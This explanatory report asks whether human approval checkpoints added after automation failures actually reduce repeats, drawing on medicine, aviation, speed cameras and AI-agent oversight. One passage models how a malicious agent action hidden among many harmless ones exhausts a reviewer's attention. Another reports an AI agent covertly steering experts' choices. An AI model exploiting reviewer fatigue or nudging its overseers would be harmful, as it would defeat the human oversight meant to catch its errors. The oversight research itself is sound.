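# Do Human Checkpoints Added After Automation Failures Prevent Repeats?

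## What a post-incident checkpoint is, and how to tell whether it worked

A post-incident checkpoint is a human check that an organisation adds to an automated system after the system has failed. The person may have to approve what the system proposes, watch it while it works, or stand ready to stop it. Companies and regulators have added such checks after air accidents, car crashes, trading losses and friendly-fire deaths. The reasoning is that a sensible person would have noticed the machine's mistake, so someone should look next time. The question is whether the same failure then becomes rarer or the organisation only collects approvals.

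Policymakers have tended to assume that human oversight works. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies from around the world and found that they rarely cite evidence that people can provide this oversight. Green worried that such policies create a false sense of security, so that an agency adopts a faulty algorithm because a person will sign off on each result.

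Many hospital wards use a similar checkpoint, requiring two nurses to verify the patient and the dose before either gives a high-risk drug. The second nurse may work out the dose from scratch or may just hear a colleague read out the number and nod, and the chart carries two signatures in both cases. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a 2026 review, describes checks ranging from independent verification to "primed" confirmation and warns that a completed record does not guarantee a real check.

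### Kinds of check, and the alternatives to them

Checkpoints differ in when the person comes in. Some require approval before an action, so nothing happens until someone agrees, as with the second nurse. Others have a person supervise while the system acts, and that person has to notice trouble in time, like the driver of a car that steers itself. Review after an action can reverse a decision or correct the system, but it comes too late to prevent the first harm. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor, treats real-time oversight as the most consequential because the person can still step in before the output takes effect. It also warns that when people check only a sample of cases afterwards, errors in the rest may never be found.

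The most useful measure of a checkpoint is its catch rate, the share of dangerous or wrong items it stops. A checkpoint is a rubber stamp if its reviewers are hardly more likely to reject dangerous items than sound ones. Two human tendencies make rubber-stamping more likely. Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's output, or its lack of an alert, instead of checking the evidence oneself. Review fatigue is the fall in a reviewer's catch rate as items or alerts pile up.

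Some reforms depend less on people. A soft block is a warning that the operator can dismiss and proceed, such as a message on a drug pump that the dose looks high. A hard block stops the action, and the operator cannot override it. For example, the pump will not deliver more than a set maximum. Hard blocks are a type of engineered control, which changes the machine or its limits so that safety does not depend on anyone's attention. A soft block is a checkpoint, because its effect depends on what the person does with the warning. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports that the Institute for Safe Medication Practices ranks checklists and double checks fourth in effectiveness among seven strategies for reducing drug errors.

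### The arithmetic of a checkpoint

Three quantities determine how many failures pass an approval checkpoint:

failures that get through = items × danger rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose an automated system takes 10,000 actions a day and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, which makes 10 dangerous actions a day. Reviewers who catch 90% of them let 1 through a day on average, while reviewers who catch 15% let through 8.5. The two arrangements look identical on paper, with the same rule, approval button and log of decisions.

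They also take the same time. At 30 seconds an item, 10,000 reviews a day take about 83 hours, which is more than ten people can do in eight-hour shifts without a break. The better reviewers spend about 9 hours for each dangerous action they stop, and the worse ones about 55. Few organisations will pay for this much reviewing for long. They will shorten each review, let reviewers approve items in batches, or send only the riskier-seeming items to a person, and each of these changes can lower the catch rate. If a filter sends reviewers 8 of the 10 dangerous actions and they stop 90% of those, the overall catch rate is 72%, and 2.8 dangerous actions a day get through.

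The formula also includes the danger rate, so lowering that rate reduces the number of dangerous actions that get through. An engineered control that cuts it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would leave one dangerous action a day, the same result as the 90% catch rate, without a reviewer or the 83 hours of review.

A common response to a weak checkpoint is to add a second reviewer. If each reviewer misses 10% of dangerous items and their errors are independent, both miss the same item only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). At ten dangerous actions a day, one then gets through every ten days on average. This low rate depends on independence. In general, the pair's miss rate is the first reviewer's miss rate multiplied by the chance that the second misses an item the first has missed. If the second reviewer approves 80% of what the first wrongly approved, the pair misses 8%, and 0.8 dangerous actions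 a day get through, only slightly fewer than the one a day that a single reviewer would miss.

Two reviewers may make the same error because they look at the same misleading screen, share a gap in training, or find the same items hard. The second may also check less carefully because a colleague has already signed. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential "four-eyes" check, in which the second person sees the first decision, from a parallel one, in which both judge without knowing the other's verdict. The parallel design removes the influence of the first signature, but it doesn't help reviewers catch an error that is invisible on both screens.

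Research on nurses double-checking medicines fits this caution. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes* describes a classic study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines when two nurses checked and 2.98 when one did. Taken at face value, the second nurse prevented about 29% of the errors that would have reached patients, but the researchers questioned whether so small a difference mattered clinically. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say that double-checking is better than single-checking. Most of the comparisons did not establish whether the two checks were independent, so it remains unclear whether an independent second check catches few errors or whether nurses seldom carried one out.

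### Why a falling incident count can mislead

Organisations want to know whether a checkpoint reduces recurrence, which is the rate of later failures by the same mechanism as the one that prompted the reform, relative to exposure. Exposure is the amount of activity in which a failure could occur, such as flights, miles, orders or posts. Organisations usually judge a checkpoint by counting incidents before and after it was added, but raw counts are a poor guide to recurrence.

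Serious failures are rare, and small counts vary a lot by chance. One hospital in Victoria, Australia, let a single nurse check medicines that had previously needed two, and compared seven months of incident reports with the same months a year earlier. There were four reported errors under single checking and five under double checking. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* notes that the study did not report the statistical power it needed to detect a difference. Counts this small are compatible with either a harmless change or a fairly harmful one.

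The Poisson distribution shows how much variation to expect in the number of events. It gives the probability of each possible count when events occur independently at a steady average rate. If the average is λ a year, the chance of a year with no events is e^(−λ), and the chance of exactly one is λe^(−λ).

Suppose a company has 4 failures in a year, adds a checkpoint, and has 1 or none the next year. How strongly the drop suggests that the checkpoint worked depends on the true failure rate beforehand. If the rate was 4 a year and the checkpoint did nothing, the chance of 1 failure or none is e^(−4) × (1 + 4), or about 9%, so the drop would be fair evidence for the checkpoint. If the first year was unlucky and the true rate was only 2, that chance is e^(−2) × (1 + 2), or about 41%, and the drop would be weak evidence.

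Organisations add checkpoints because they have just had a bad year, and that year may have been bad by chance. Suppose a hundred companies each have a true rate of 2 failures a year. By chance alone, about 14 of them will have 4 or more failures in a given year, and those 14 will average about 4.5. If they then add checkpoints that do nothing, their average will still drop to about 2 the next year, and about seven of them could truthfully report that their failures had fallen by more than half. This is regression to the mean, the tendency for an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

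Authorities site speed cameras much as organisations add checkpoints, where things have recently gone wrong, and road-safety researchers have measured how this inflates the apparent benefit. Mountain, Hirst and Maher (2004), in *Costing lives or saving lives*, studied 62 fixed cameras on British roads with a 30 mph limit. Within 500 metres of the cameras, fatal and serious accidents fell by 34%. Regression to the mean accounted for 18 percentage points of that fall and the national trend for 5. That left 11 points for the cameras, with an uncertainty range from a 26% fall to a 9% rise. Injury accidents of all severities, which were about six times as numerous, fell by 26%, and regression accounted for only 5 points. The cameras' own effect on these accidents, partly hidden by a rising national trend, was a 25% reduction, clearly distinguishable from zero. Regression therefore inflated the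 apparent benefit most for the rarest and most serious accidents, the kind most likely to prompt a reform.

To separate luck from danger, Mountain and colleagues estimated each site's underlying accident level as a weighted average:

underlying level = α × (level expected at similar sites) + (1 − α) × (the site's own count)

The weight α equals 1 / (1 + μ/K), where μ is the level expected at similar sites and K reflects how alike those sites are. The more they differ, the more weight the site's own count gets. For one common type of road, K was 1.9. If similar sites would have 2 accidents in the period and this one had 4, α is about 0.49 and the best estimate of the underlying level is 3, so about half of the excess was probably chance.

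The correction can mislead if the comparison sites are not similar enough to the camera sites. *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras* (Allsop, 2010) reviewed a national evaluation that applied the same correction to 216 urban sites. It cut the apparent fall in fatal or serious collisions from 38.9% to 23.5% at fixed cameras and from 51.6% to 17.6% at mobile ones. Allsop thought this correction was too severe because engineers and police had picked the sites partly for their history of speed-related collisions. Those sites probably had a higher normal collision rate than the ordinary roads in the comparison, so chance explained less of their high count before the cameras were installed. Allsop concluded that cameras at more than 4,000 sites had spared around 1,000 people from death or serious injury in a single year. A later study, reported in Road Safety GB's *Speed cameras deliver 'significant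 reduction in road traffic accidents'*, used a different statistical method and put the reduction in accidents at as much as 30%.

So accounting for regression to the mean can shrink an apparent benefit without eliminating it. Allsop's objection also applies to checkpoints. A company that has just had a disaster may be a typical company that was unlucky, or it may be worse than its peers. If it was only unlucky, we should expect more improvement without any intervention than if it is worse, but a handful of incidents is too few to tell which is true.

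Exposure can also shift. About 5 points of the cameras' effect came from drivers taking other routes, and some of the accidents may have moved to those routes. If an operator halves its use of a system after a failure and incidents also halve, each use is as dangerous as before. Growth in use can hide an improvement, since the rate per use halves when incidents rise from 4 to 6 while use triples.

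After a serious failure, an organisation is likely to repair the software, retrain staff and tighten limits in the same few months that it introduces a human approval. Even a real fall in the failure rate then can't be attributed to the approval alone. The approval is often the most visible change and tends to get the credit, though the repair may have removed the fault before any reviewer could catch it.

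A record of zero repeats is weak evidence that the failure rate has fallen unless the record is long. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) restates a rule for surgeons who report operations without complications. If an event has not happened in n trials, and n is above 30, the upper 95% limit on its probability is roughly 3/n. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where p is the highest probability that still leaves a 5% chance of no events in n trials. A thousand uses without a failure are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 3 in 1,000. If the original failure happened once in 10,000 uses, the system needs about 30,000 uses without a failure before its record alone shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate has fallen. By the same rule, one year without a failure is compatible with a true average of up to 3 failures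 a year.

### Better evidence

Real failures are rare, so the most direct way to test a checkpoint is to create some. A seeded test secretly places a known error in a reviewer's queue and records whether the reviewer stops it. Airports routinely use software that projects the image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds, the software reveals whether the threat was fictional. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million such tests on 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

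Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 tests per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance. That is enough for comparing groups. Decisions about an individual, such as compulsory retraining, usually require at least 0.8, which took 214 tests on average. Scores rose over time, and by the last half-year so many screeners were near the maximum that even 0.7 required 189 tests. The researchers could not tell whether screeners had become better at the job or had learned to recognise the images.

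The airport also checked the scores independently by sending people through with real prohibited items. Screeners who did well on the projected images were more likely to find the real items, so the seeded tests did measure detection skill. Overall, though, screeners caught 79% of the real items, a lower share than of the projected ones, some of which look artificial. A seeded test is therefore better for ranking reviewers or tracking change over time than for estimating the true catch rate.

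The difficulty of the test matters just as much. Fortune (2015) reported that US government testers posing as passengers got weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. That is a catch rate of about 4%, compared with 79% at the European airport. The American testers tried to get past the whole checkpoint, including pat-downs, while the European figure covers only items in bags under X-ray. A catch rate applies only to the kind of dangerous item tested, so a test of a post-incident checkpoint should include items like the one that caused the incident.

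Approval rates are much easier to collect than catch rates. A high approval rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping on its own, though people often cite it as proof. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of actions and a reviewer who never looks approves 100%. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS rightly takes this figure as a reason to ask whether the officers were exercising their own judgement, since a good tool could also produce such high agreement. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, but most of those prompts are probably for safe actions. The more informative figure in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) comes from a seeded test in which 143 of 1,053 testers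 stopped a dangerous command.

A full test also measures how often reviewers reject sound items. A reviewer who rejected 15% of all items at random would have a 15% catch rate without checking anything, and would block about 1,500 sound actions a day in the example above. The European airport could not supply the rate of wrongful rejections because its system kept only total counts of rejected bags, many of which broke the rules on liquids or electronics but held no threat.

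Finding out whether a checkpoint reduces harm in actual use requires comparing places with and without it, because seeded tests show only whether reviewers notice planted errors. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* notes that regression is easily mistaken for a programme's effect when there is no equivalent comparison group, and suggests looking at periods without any intervention to see how far bad results improve on their own. A staggered introduction is a stronger test. An organisation with forty sites could repair the software at all of them in January, add human approval at twenty chosen at random, and extend it to the others in July. For six months the two groups would share the repair, the trend and the bad history, and would differ only in the approval step. If serious failures were too rare to compare even across forty sites, near misses or smaller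 errors of the same type could be compared instead, as injury accidents were for the cameras.

Green would require an agency to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works before relying on it. Organisations under public pressure after an accident seldom wait for that evidence, so they often have only the incident record to judge by. That record shows failure more clearly than success. One repeat by the same mechanism, with a reviewer in place, proves that the checkpoint can fail, and investigators can often find out what the reviewer saw and why the item passed. A period without repeats provides no such detail, and its weight as evidence depends on how much exposure it covers and what else changed at the same time.

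## Why reviewers approve errors they should stop

In most laboratory versions of a checkpoint, reviewers have access to evidence of the machine's error, but many approve the error anyway. Psychologists have studied four reasons: people follow the machine instead of checking for themselves, their attention declines during long periods of monitoring, they miss things that are rare, and they learn to dismiss alerts that rarely matter. These causes often act together, and a remedy for one may do little for another.

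### Automation bias

Automation bias leads to two types of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction although other evidence contradicts it. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, measured both with a simple flight simulation. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Over eight short flights, 100 events called for a button press, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

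Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it, who had been watching the gauges all along. When the aid's instruction was wrong, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, and nearly a quarter of them followed it every time.

Even so, the aid improved the overall score because it was right most of the time. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. But they did badly at catching the aid's own errors, which is what a post-incident checkpoint depends on, and an organisation that looked only at the overall score would miss this.

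The students had not assumed the aid was infallible; on average they estimated its reliability at about 82%, when it was actually 94%. Those who said the aid let them off-load responsibility for monitoring made more errors. A plausible explanation is that people check less often after the aid has been right many times in a row, because checking takes effort and almost never changes the answer. The habit would then go uncorrected, because people usually don't find out when they miss an event the aid didn't announce.

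Professionals make these errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator study in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms alongside suggestions supposedly from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right and the most experienced about 45%.

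Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on automation bias in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that it affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals. They linked it to attention, since people monitor a machine least well when they have other tasks to do at the same time. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it, although some experiments have found that training reduces it.

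### When the machine gives reasons

Current AI systems can give written reasons for each recommendation. These might help a reviewer find the flaw in a bad recommendation, or they might make the recommendation more convincing. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities with 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, who screened 48 entries to a global health competition. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: alone, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or with the recommendation and the reasons for it.

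Evaluators with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. On subjective criteria, they followed the AI's recommendation 12 points more often when it came with reasons. Reasons made no significant difference on objective criteria, and experts were as susceptible as other evaluators. Lane and colleagues point out that a language model produces its rationale by the same process as its recommendation, so the rationale does not describe how the model reached its answer. A reviewer who treats the rationale as separate evidence counts the same evidence twice.

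It is less certain whether the extra agreement led to worse decisions. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) cites a later version of the study, in which recommendations without reasons improved decisions compared with unaided screening, but recommendations with reasons did not. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reported that persuaded evaluators went against an expert panel's decisions and passed over promising entries. In an earlier analysis, however, both AI groups outperformed unaided screeners.

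Other recent experiments also find that explanations raise people's agreement more reliably than their accuracy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), a large behavioural experiment, written explanations made people somewhat more likely to rely on AI predictions but did not substantially change the accuracy of their decisions, however persuasive the explanations were. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a study of primary care physicians and laypeople in which explanations did harm in some situations.

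SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes an experiment by Ruth Cohen and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's errors when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when it gave only a confidence figure. The differences among the four forms of support tested fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055). Cohen and colleagues dropped the word "persuasion" from their title and concluded that no single form of support works for every task. An explanation is most likely to help when the reviewer can check it against something else.

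An AI system can also steer people without making any identifiable error. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used a coding agent to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They faced five decisions, each with two defensible options, such as measuring crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. Random draws determined which option the agent favoured, and the analysts did not know this. They chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, adds that about half of the analysts surveyed later rated the final recommendation as more their own ideas than the AI's. Neither option was wrong, so the trial measured influence, not missed errors. But it suggests that reviewers can approve an agent's choice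 while believing they made it themselves.

### Long watches and rare errors

A person who supervises a machine has to stay alert through long periods when nothing is wrong. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) had observers watch a pointer for two hours as it moved around a blank clock face in small jumps, one a second, and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% in the first half hour and between 26% and 28% in each later half hour. Most of the decline in detection came early, so shortening a shift from eight hours to four would do little to prevent it.

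People also miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Two things change as targets become rare. Searchers learn that "nothing here" is almost always the right answer, so they stop looking sooner. They also demand stronger evidence before they raise an alarm. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of deciding from uncertain evidence, shows that the second change can be sensible. If p is the share of items that are dangerous, a reviewer who wants to make as few errors as possible should reject an item only when

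strength of evidence for danger > (1 − p) / p

where the strength of evidence is how many times more likely that evidence would be if the item were dangerous than if it were sound. When half the items are dangerous, anything above 1 is enough. When 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, the evidence must be 999 times likelier under danger. If the organisation considers a miss 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should fall to about 2. A reviewer whom managers judge on speed and overall accuracy has little reason to use that lower threshold, and will approve doubtful items even when fully awake.

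Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital's ordinary workload over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a laboratory session where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. A test that plants errors much more often than they normally occur will therefore overstate how well reviewers catch errors in ordinary work.

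A repair that makes failures rarer can therefore make reviewers worse at catching those that remain. On the figures from Wolfe and colleagues, the miss rate nearly doubles when the share of dangerous items falls from 10% to 1%, so the number that get through would fall by a factor of about five instead of ten. The repair is still well worth making, but the checkpoint adds less protection afterward.

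Reviewers also have less incentive to look for errors when errors are rare. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that more reliable AI makes it harder and costlier to motivate people to oversee it. Suppose, for example, that properly checking an item takes effort worth 10 cents to a reviewer, and the employer pays a bonus for each error found. To make checking worthwhile, the bonus has to be at least $10 if 1 item in 100 is wrong, and at least $1,000 if 1 in 10,000 is wrong.

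### Frequent alerts

An alert is meant to help reviewers catch rare errors by telling them when to look, but it fails if it appears too often. Hospital prescribing software provides the best evidence because it produces so many alerts. These are mostly soft blocks, such as a warning that two drugs interact. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed the research and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts.

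A high override rate, like a high approval rate, can reflect either good judgment or inattention. Many of these alerts concern a drug combination that the patient has taken safely for years, and doctors are right to dismiss them. The danger is habituation, in which people respond less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. Each harmless dismissal makes the next one easier, until the doctor closes alerts without reading them and can miss the one that matters because it looks like the rest.

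Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same patient visit, and by 10% with each 5-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. Clinicians' response to newly introduced alerts did not decline over time. These results fit better with clinicians ignoring alerts when there are too many at once, or when most carry no new information, than with simple habituation, in which exposure alone makes people less responsive.

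### A model in which more review lowers safety

If each review uses up some of the reviewer's attention, sending more items to a person can let more dangerous ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a model of this for AI agents that run commands and edit files. A guard program gives each proposed action a risk score. Actions below a threshold go ahead automatically, and the rest go to a person. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of stopping a dangerous action, depends on how many reviews have come before:

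reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes for 25 reviews, then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further one until reliability levels off at 20% after 65 reviews. If this reviewer received 1,000 actions with the dangerous ones spread evenly among them, they would catch only about 24% of the dangerous ones.

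Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions chosen to be hard, 83 of which needed human approval or blocking. The table gives the share of those 83 dangerous actions that got through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Danger getting through at that share | Danger getting through if all are reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

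In every case, reviewing everything was worse than reviewing about two-thirds. An extra review adds expected catches equal to the chance that the action is dangerous multiplied by the reviewer's current reliability. But it also tires the reviewer slightly, and while reliability is falling, this loses 0.02 expected catches for each dangerous action still to come in the queue. Suppose ten dangerous actions are still to come and reliability is 60%. Reviewing an action with a 10% chance of being dangerous adds 0.06 expected catches and loses up to 0.2, so it is better to let that action through.

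In the model, an attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. With a capacity of 25 and a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack needed only 50 harmless actions to succeed 40% of the time. With a guard that sent only 26%, it needed about 100.

No human reviewers took part, and Turan says the result follows from the assumed decline. The model's reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers during a break, and the model ignores the effect of rare targets. Two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, whereas almost all would be safe in ordinary use. Turan was the only person who labelled the actions, and three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately about which were risky. The hospital evidence supports the assumption that people respond less to each alert when they get more of them.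 It does not show how much a person approving an agent's commands can handle, or whether reliability falls in a straight line.

### Second reviewers and accountability

After a failure, organisations often add another reviewer or remind the existing one to be careful. Skitka's second experiment tested both, with 48 students working alone and 96 in pairs on the same flight task. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons, while the other helped monitor the instruments and did multiplication problems to simulate a co-pilot's other duties. The researchers told some students that they could verify the aid's instructions, told others that they must, and taught others about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

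Pairs did no better than individuals at either kind of error. On average, the students missed 1.85 of six unannounced events. If two people missed events independently at that rate, a pair would have missed only about 0.6 events. Both members apparently relied on the same aid to do the monitoring. The co-pilot also had arithmetic to do, which may have contributed, though a real second reviewer usually has other work too.

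Neither the instruction to verify nor the on-screen prompt significantly reduced errors. Training that explained the errors reduced commission errors but had no effect on omission errors. Students who received it followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the published version, reports the same pattern. The difference makes sense because a wrong instruction gives people an occasion to remember the training, but they have no such cue when the aid fails to announce an event.

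Hospitals also struggle to get independent second checks. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to children. Hospital rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, but nurses checked only 36 of them (1%) independently. For 92.5%, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. The required checks were not clearly associated with fewer errors. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a dose that did not require it, although they may have done so when they had more time. Double-checking may therefore have a disappointing record in large part because nurses seldom do it independently.

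Making reviewers answer for their decisions has had mixed results. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified friends and enemies in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, unless they were held accountable for their results.

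However, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that imposing accountability on airline pilots in a simulator had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more, but they may have been more careful people. Professionals generally know that they will have to answer for an accident, so a new rule making them accountable may add little. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

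### Changing the reviewer's task

One way to make a review more independent is to have reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared this and other ways of delaying or withholding AI advice with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. These methods reduced agreement with wrong advice, but participants gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most. An organisation that adopts one should expect complaints from its reviewers.

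People who decide before seeing a recommendation may still change their answer afterwards. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to look at each partly or fully obscured aircraft and identified it as friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation, sometimes wrong, from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst, and changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a little more, and 16% among those with the most.

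Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as evidence that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But their main measure counts every switch, including switches from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, so taking advice was often reasonable. Because everyone who received advice had already given an answer, the experiment cannot show how much deciding first helped. It does suggest that an initial judgement offers little protection when the reviewer has good reason to doubt it. The same would apply to Patriot missile operators who have seconds to identify an aircraft.

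For alerts, the most successful change has been to interrupt people less often. Paterno and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*, compared a hospital that graded its alerts by severity with one that displayed them all the same way. Clinicians accepted 29% of alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second. For the most severe interactions, they accepted 100% and 34%. The graded system made the most severe alerts hard blocks that required the doctor to cancel one of the drugs, so the 100% rate is not evidence that doctors paid closer attention.

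Hard blocks can also delay necessary treatment. Strom and colleagues (2010), in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert*, tested a block that doctors could not simply click past when they ordered a risky combination with the blood thinner warfarin. Doctors dropped the order in 57% of cases, against 14% in the comparison group. The researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

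Seeded tests can improve detection as well as measure it, because they make targets less rare. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) gave searchers short bursts of images in which targets were common and told them whether each answer was right. The searchers then missed fewer targets when targets became rare again. They also raised more false alarms, so the bursts worked largely by making people more willing to report a target. This is worthwhile where a miss is much worse than a false alarm. The gain may be smaller if reviewers learn to recognise the planted items, as the European airport's screeners may have done.

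Letting people experience the machine's failures during training also makes them check more. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 students to run a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw wrong diagnoses in training later looked at more of the evidence before accepting a diagnosis. Some participants still followed a false diagnosis. The experiment was short, so it did not show whether the extra checking would last through months of correct diagnoses.

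A newer approach, called evaluative AI, sets out evidence for and against each option and leaves the verdict to the person. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people used such a system to report illegal online content. It improved the accuracy of their decisions and their handling of the AI's errors, but did not reliably improve their written reasons. The median decision took 236 seconds, compared with 204 with a conventional AI explanation. At 1,000 reports a day, that difference would add about nine hours of work, and an organisation that didn't pay for those hours would push its reviewers to skip the evidence.

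## Cockpit automation after air accidents

An airliner's autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold a height and heading or to follow a route. The pilots set the route by entering the waypoints they intend to fly over into a computer called the flight management system. The autothrottle adjusts engine power, usually to hold a speed. For most of a flight, the two pilots supervise these systems. One operates the automation, while the other talks to controllers and checks the first pilot's work. They have to notice a wrong waypoint, an unexpected change of mode, a drifting speed or a failed sensor, and they may have only seconds to take over. In laboratory studies, people do this kind of long, uneventful watching badly.

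Airlines have still become very safe. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights between 2021 and 2025. According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), the fatal accident rate for large jets was 60% lower in 2016–2025 than in the decade before. Dozens of reforms contributed to that fall, so the overall rate is weak evidence of any one reform's effect. Rates for particular types of accident are more informative.

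### Terrain warnings after Cali

In December 1995 the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 descending towards Cali, Colombia, selected the wrong radio beacon in the flight management system. The autopilot turned the aircraft off its route towards high ground, and 159 people died when it hit a mountain. Investigators call this controlled flight into terrain, which means that a crew unknowingly flies a working aircraft into the ground.

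The 757 already had a ground warning system, which US rules had required on large airliners since the 1970s. It measured the height above the ground directly below, so it gave little notice of a steep mountainside ahead. At Cali it sounded too late for the crew to climb clear. Its successor, the terrain awareness and warning system, compares the aircraft's position with a stored map, checks the terrain ahead along the flight path and displays nearby high ground. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required it on most turbine-powered aircraft with six or more passenger seats. The FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000), the text of that rule, cites studies of crashes between 1985 and 1995, with estimates that the new equipment could have prevented 95% to 100% of them. These figures were forecasts based largely on how much earlier the warnings would have come.

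The later record is close to the forecast. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), which covers Western-built jets with more than 40 seats, reports that fatal terrain crashes per flight fell by 94% in 20 years. Over the same period, the share of flights by aircraft with both a flight management system and terrain warnings rose from 68% to 99%. If every terrain crash had involved an aircraft without this equipment, and the risk to those aircraft had stayed the same, cutting their share of flights from 32% to 1% would have reduced the overall rate by 97%, slightly more than the actual fall.

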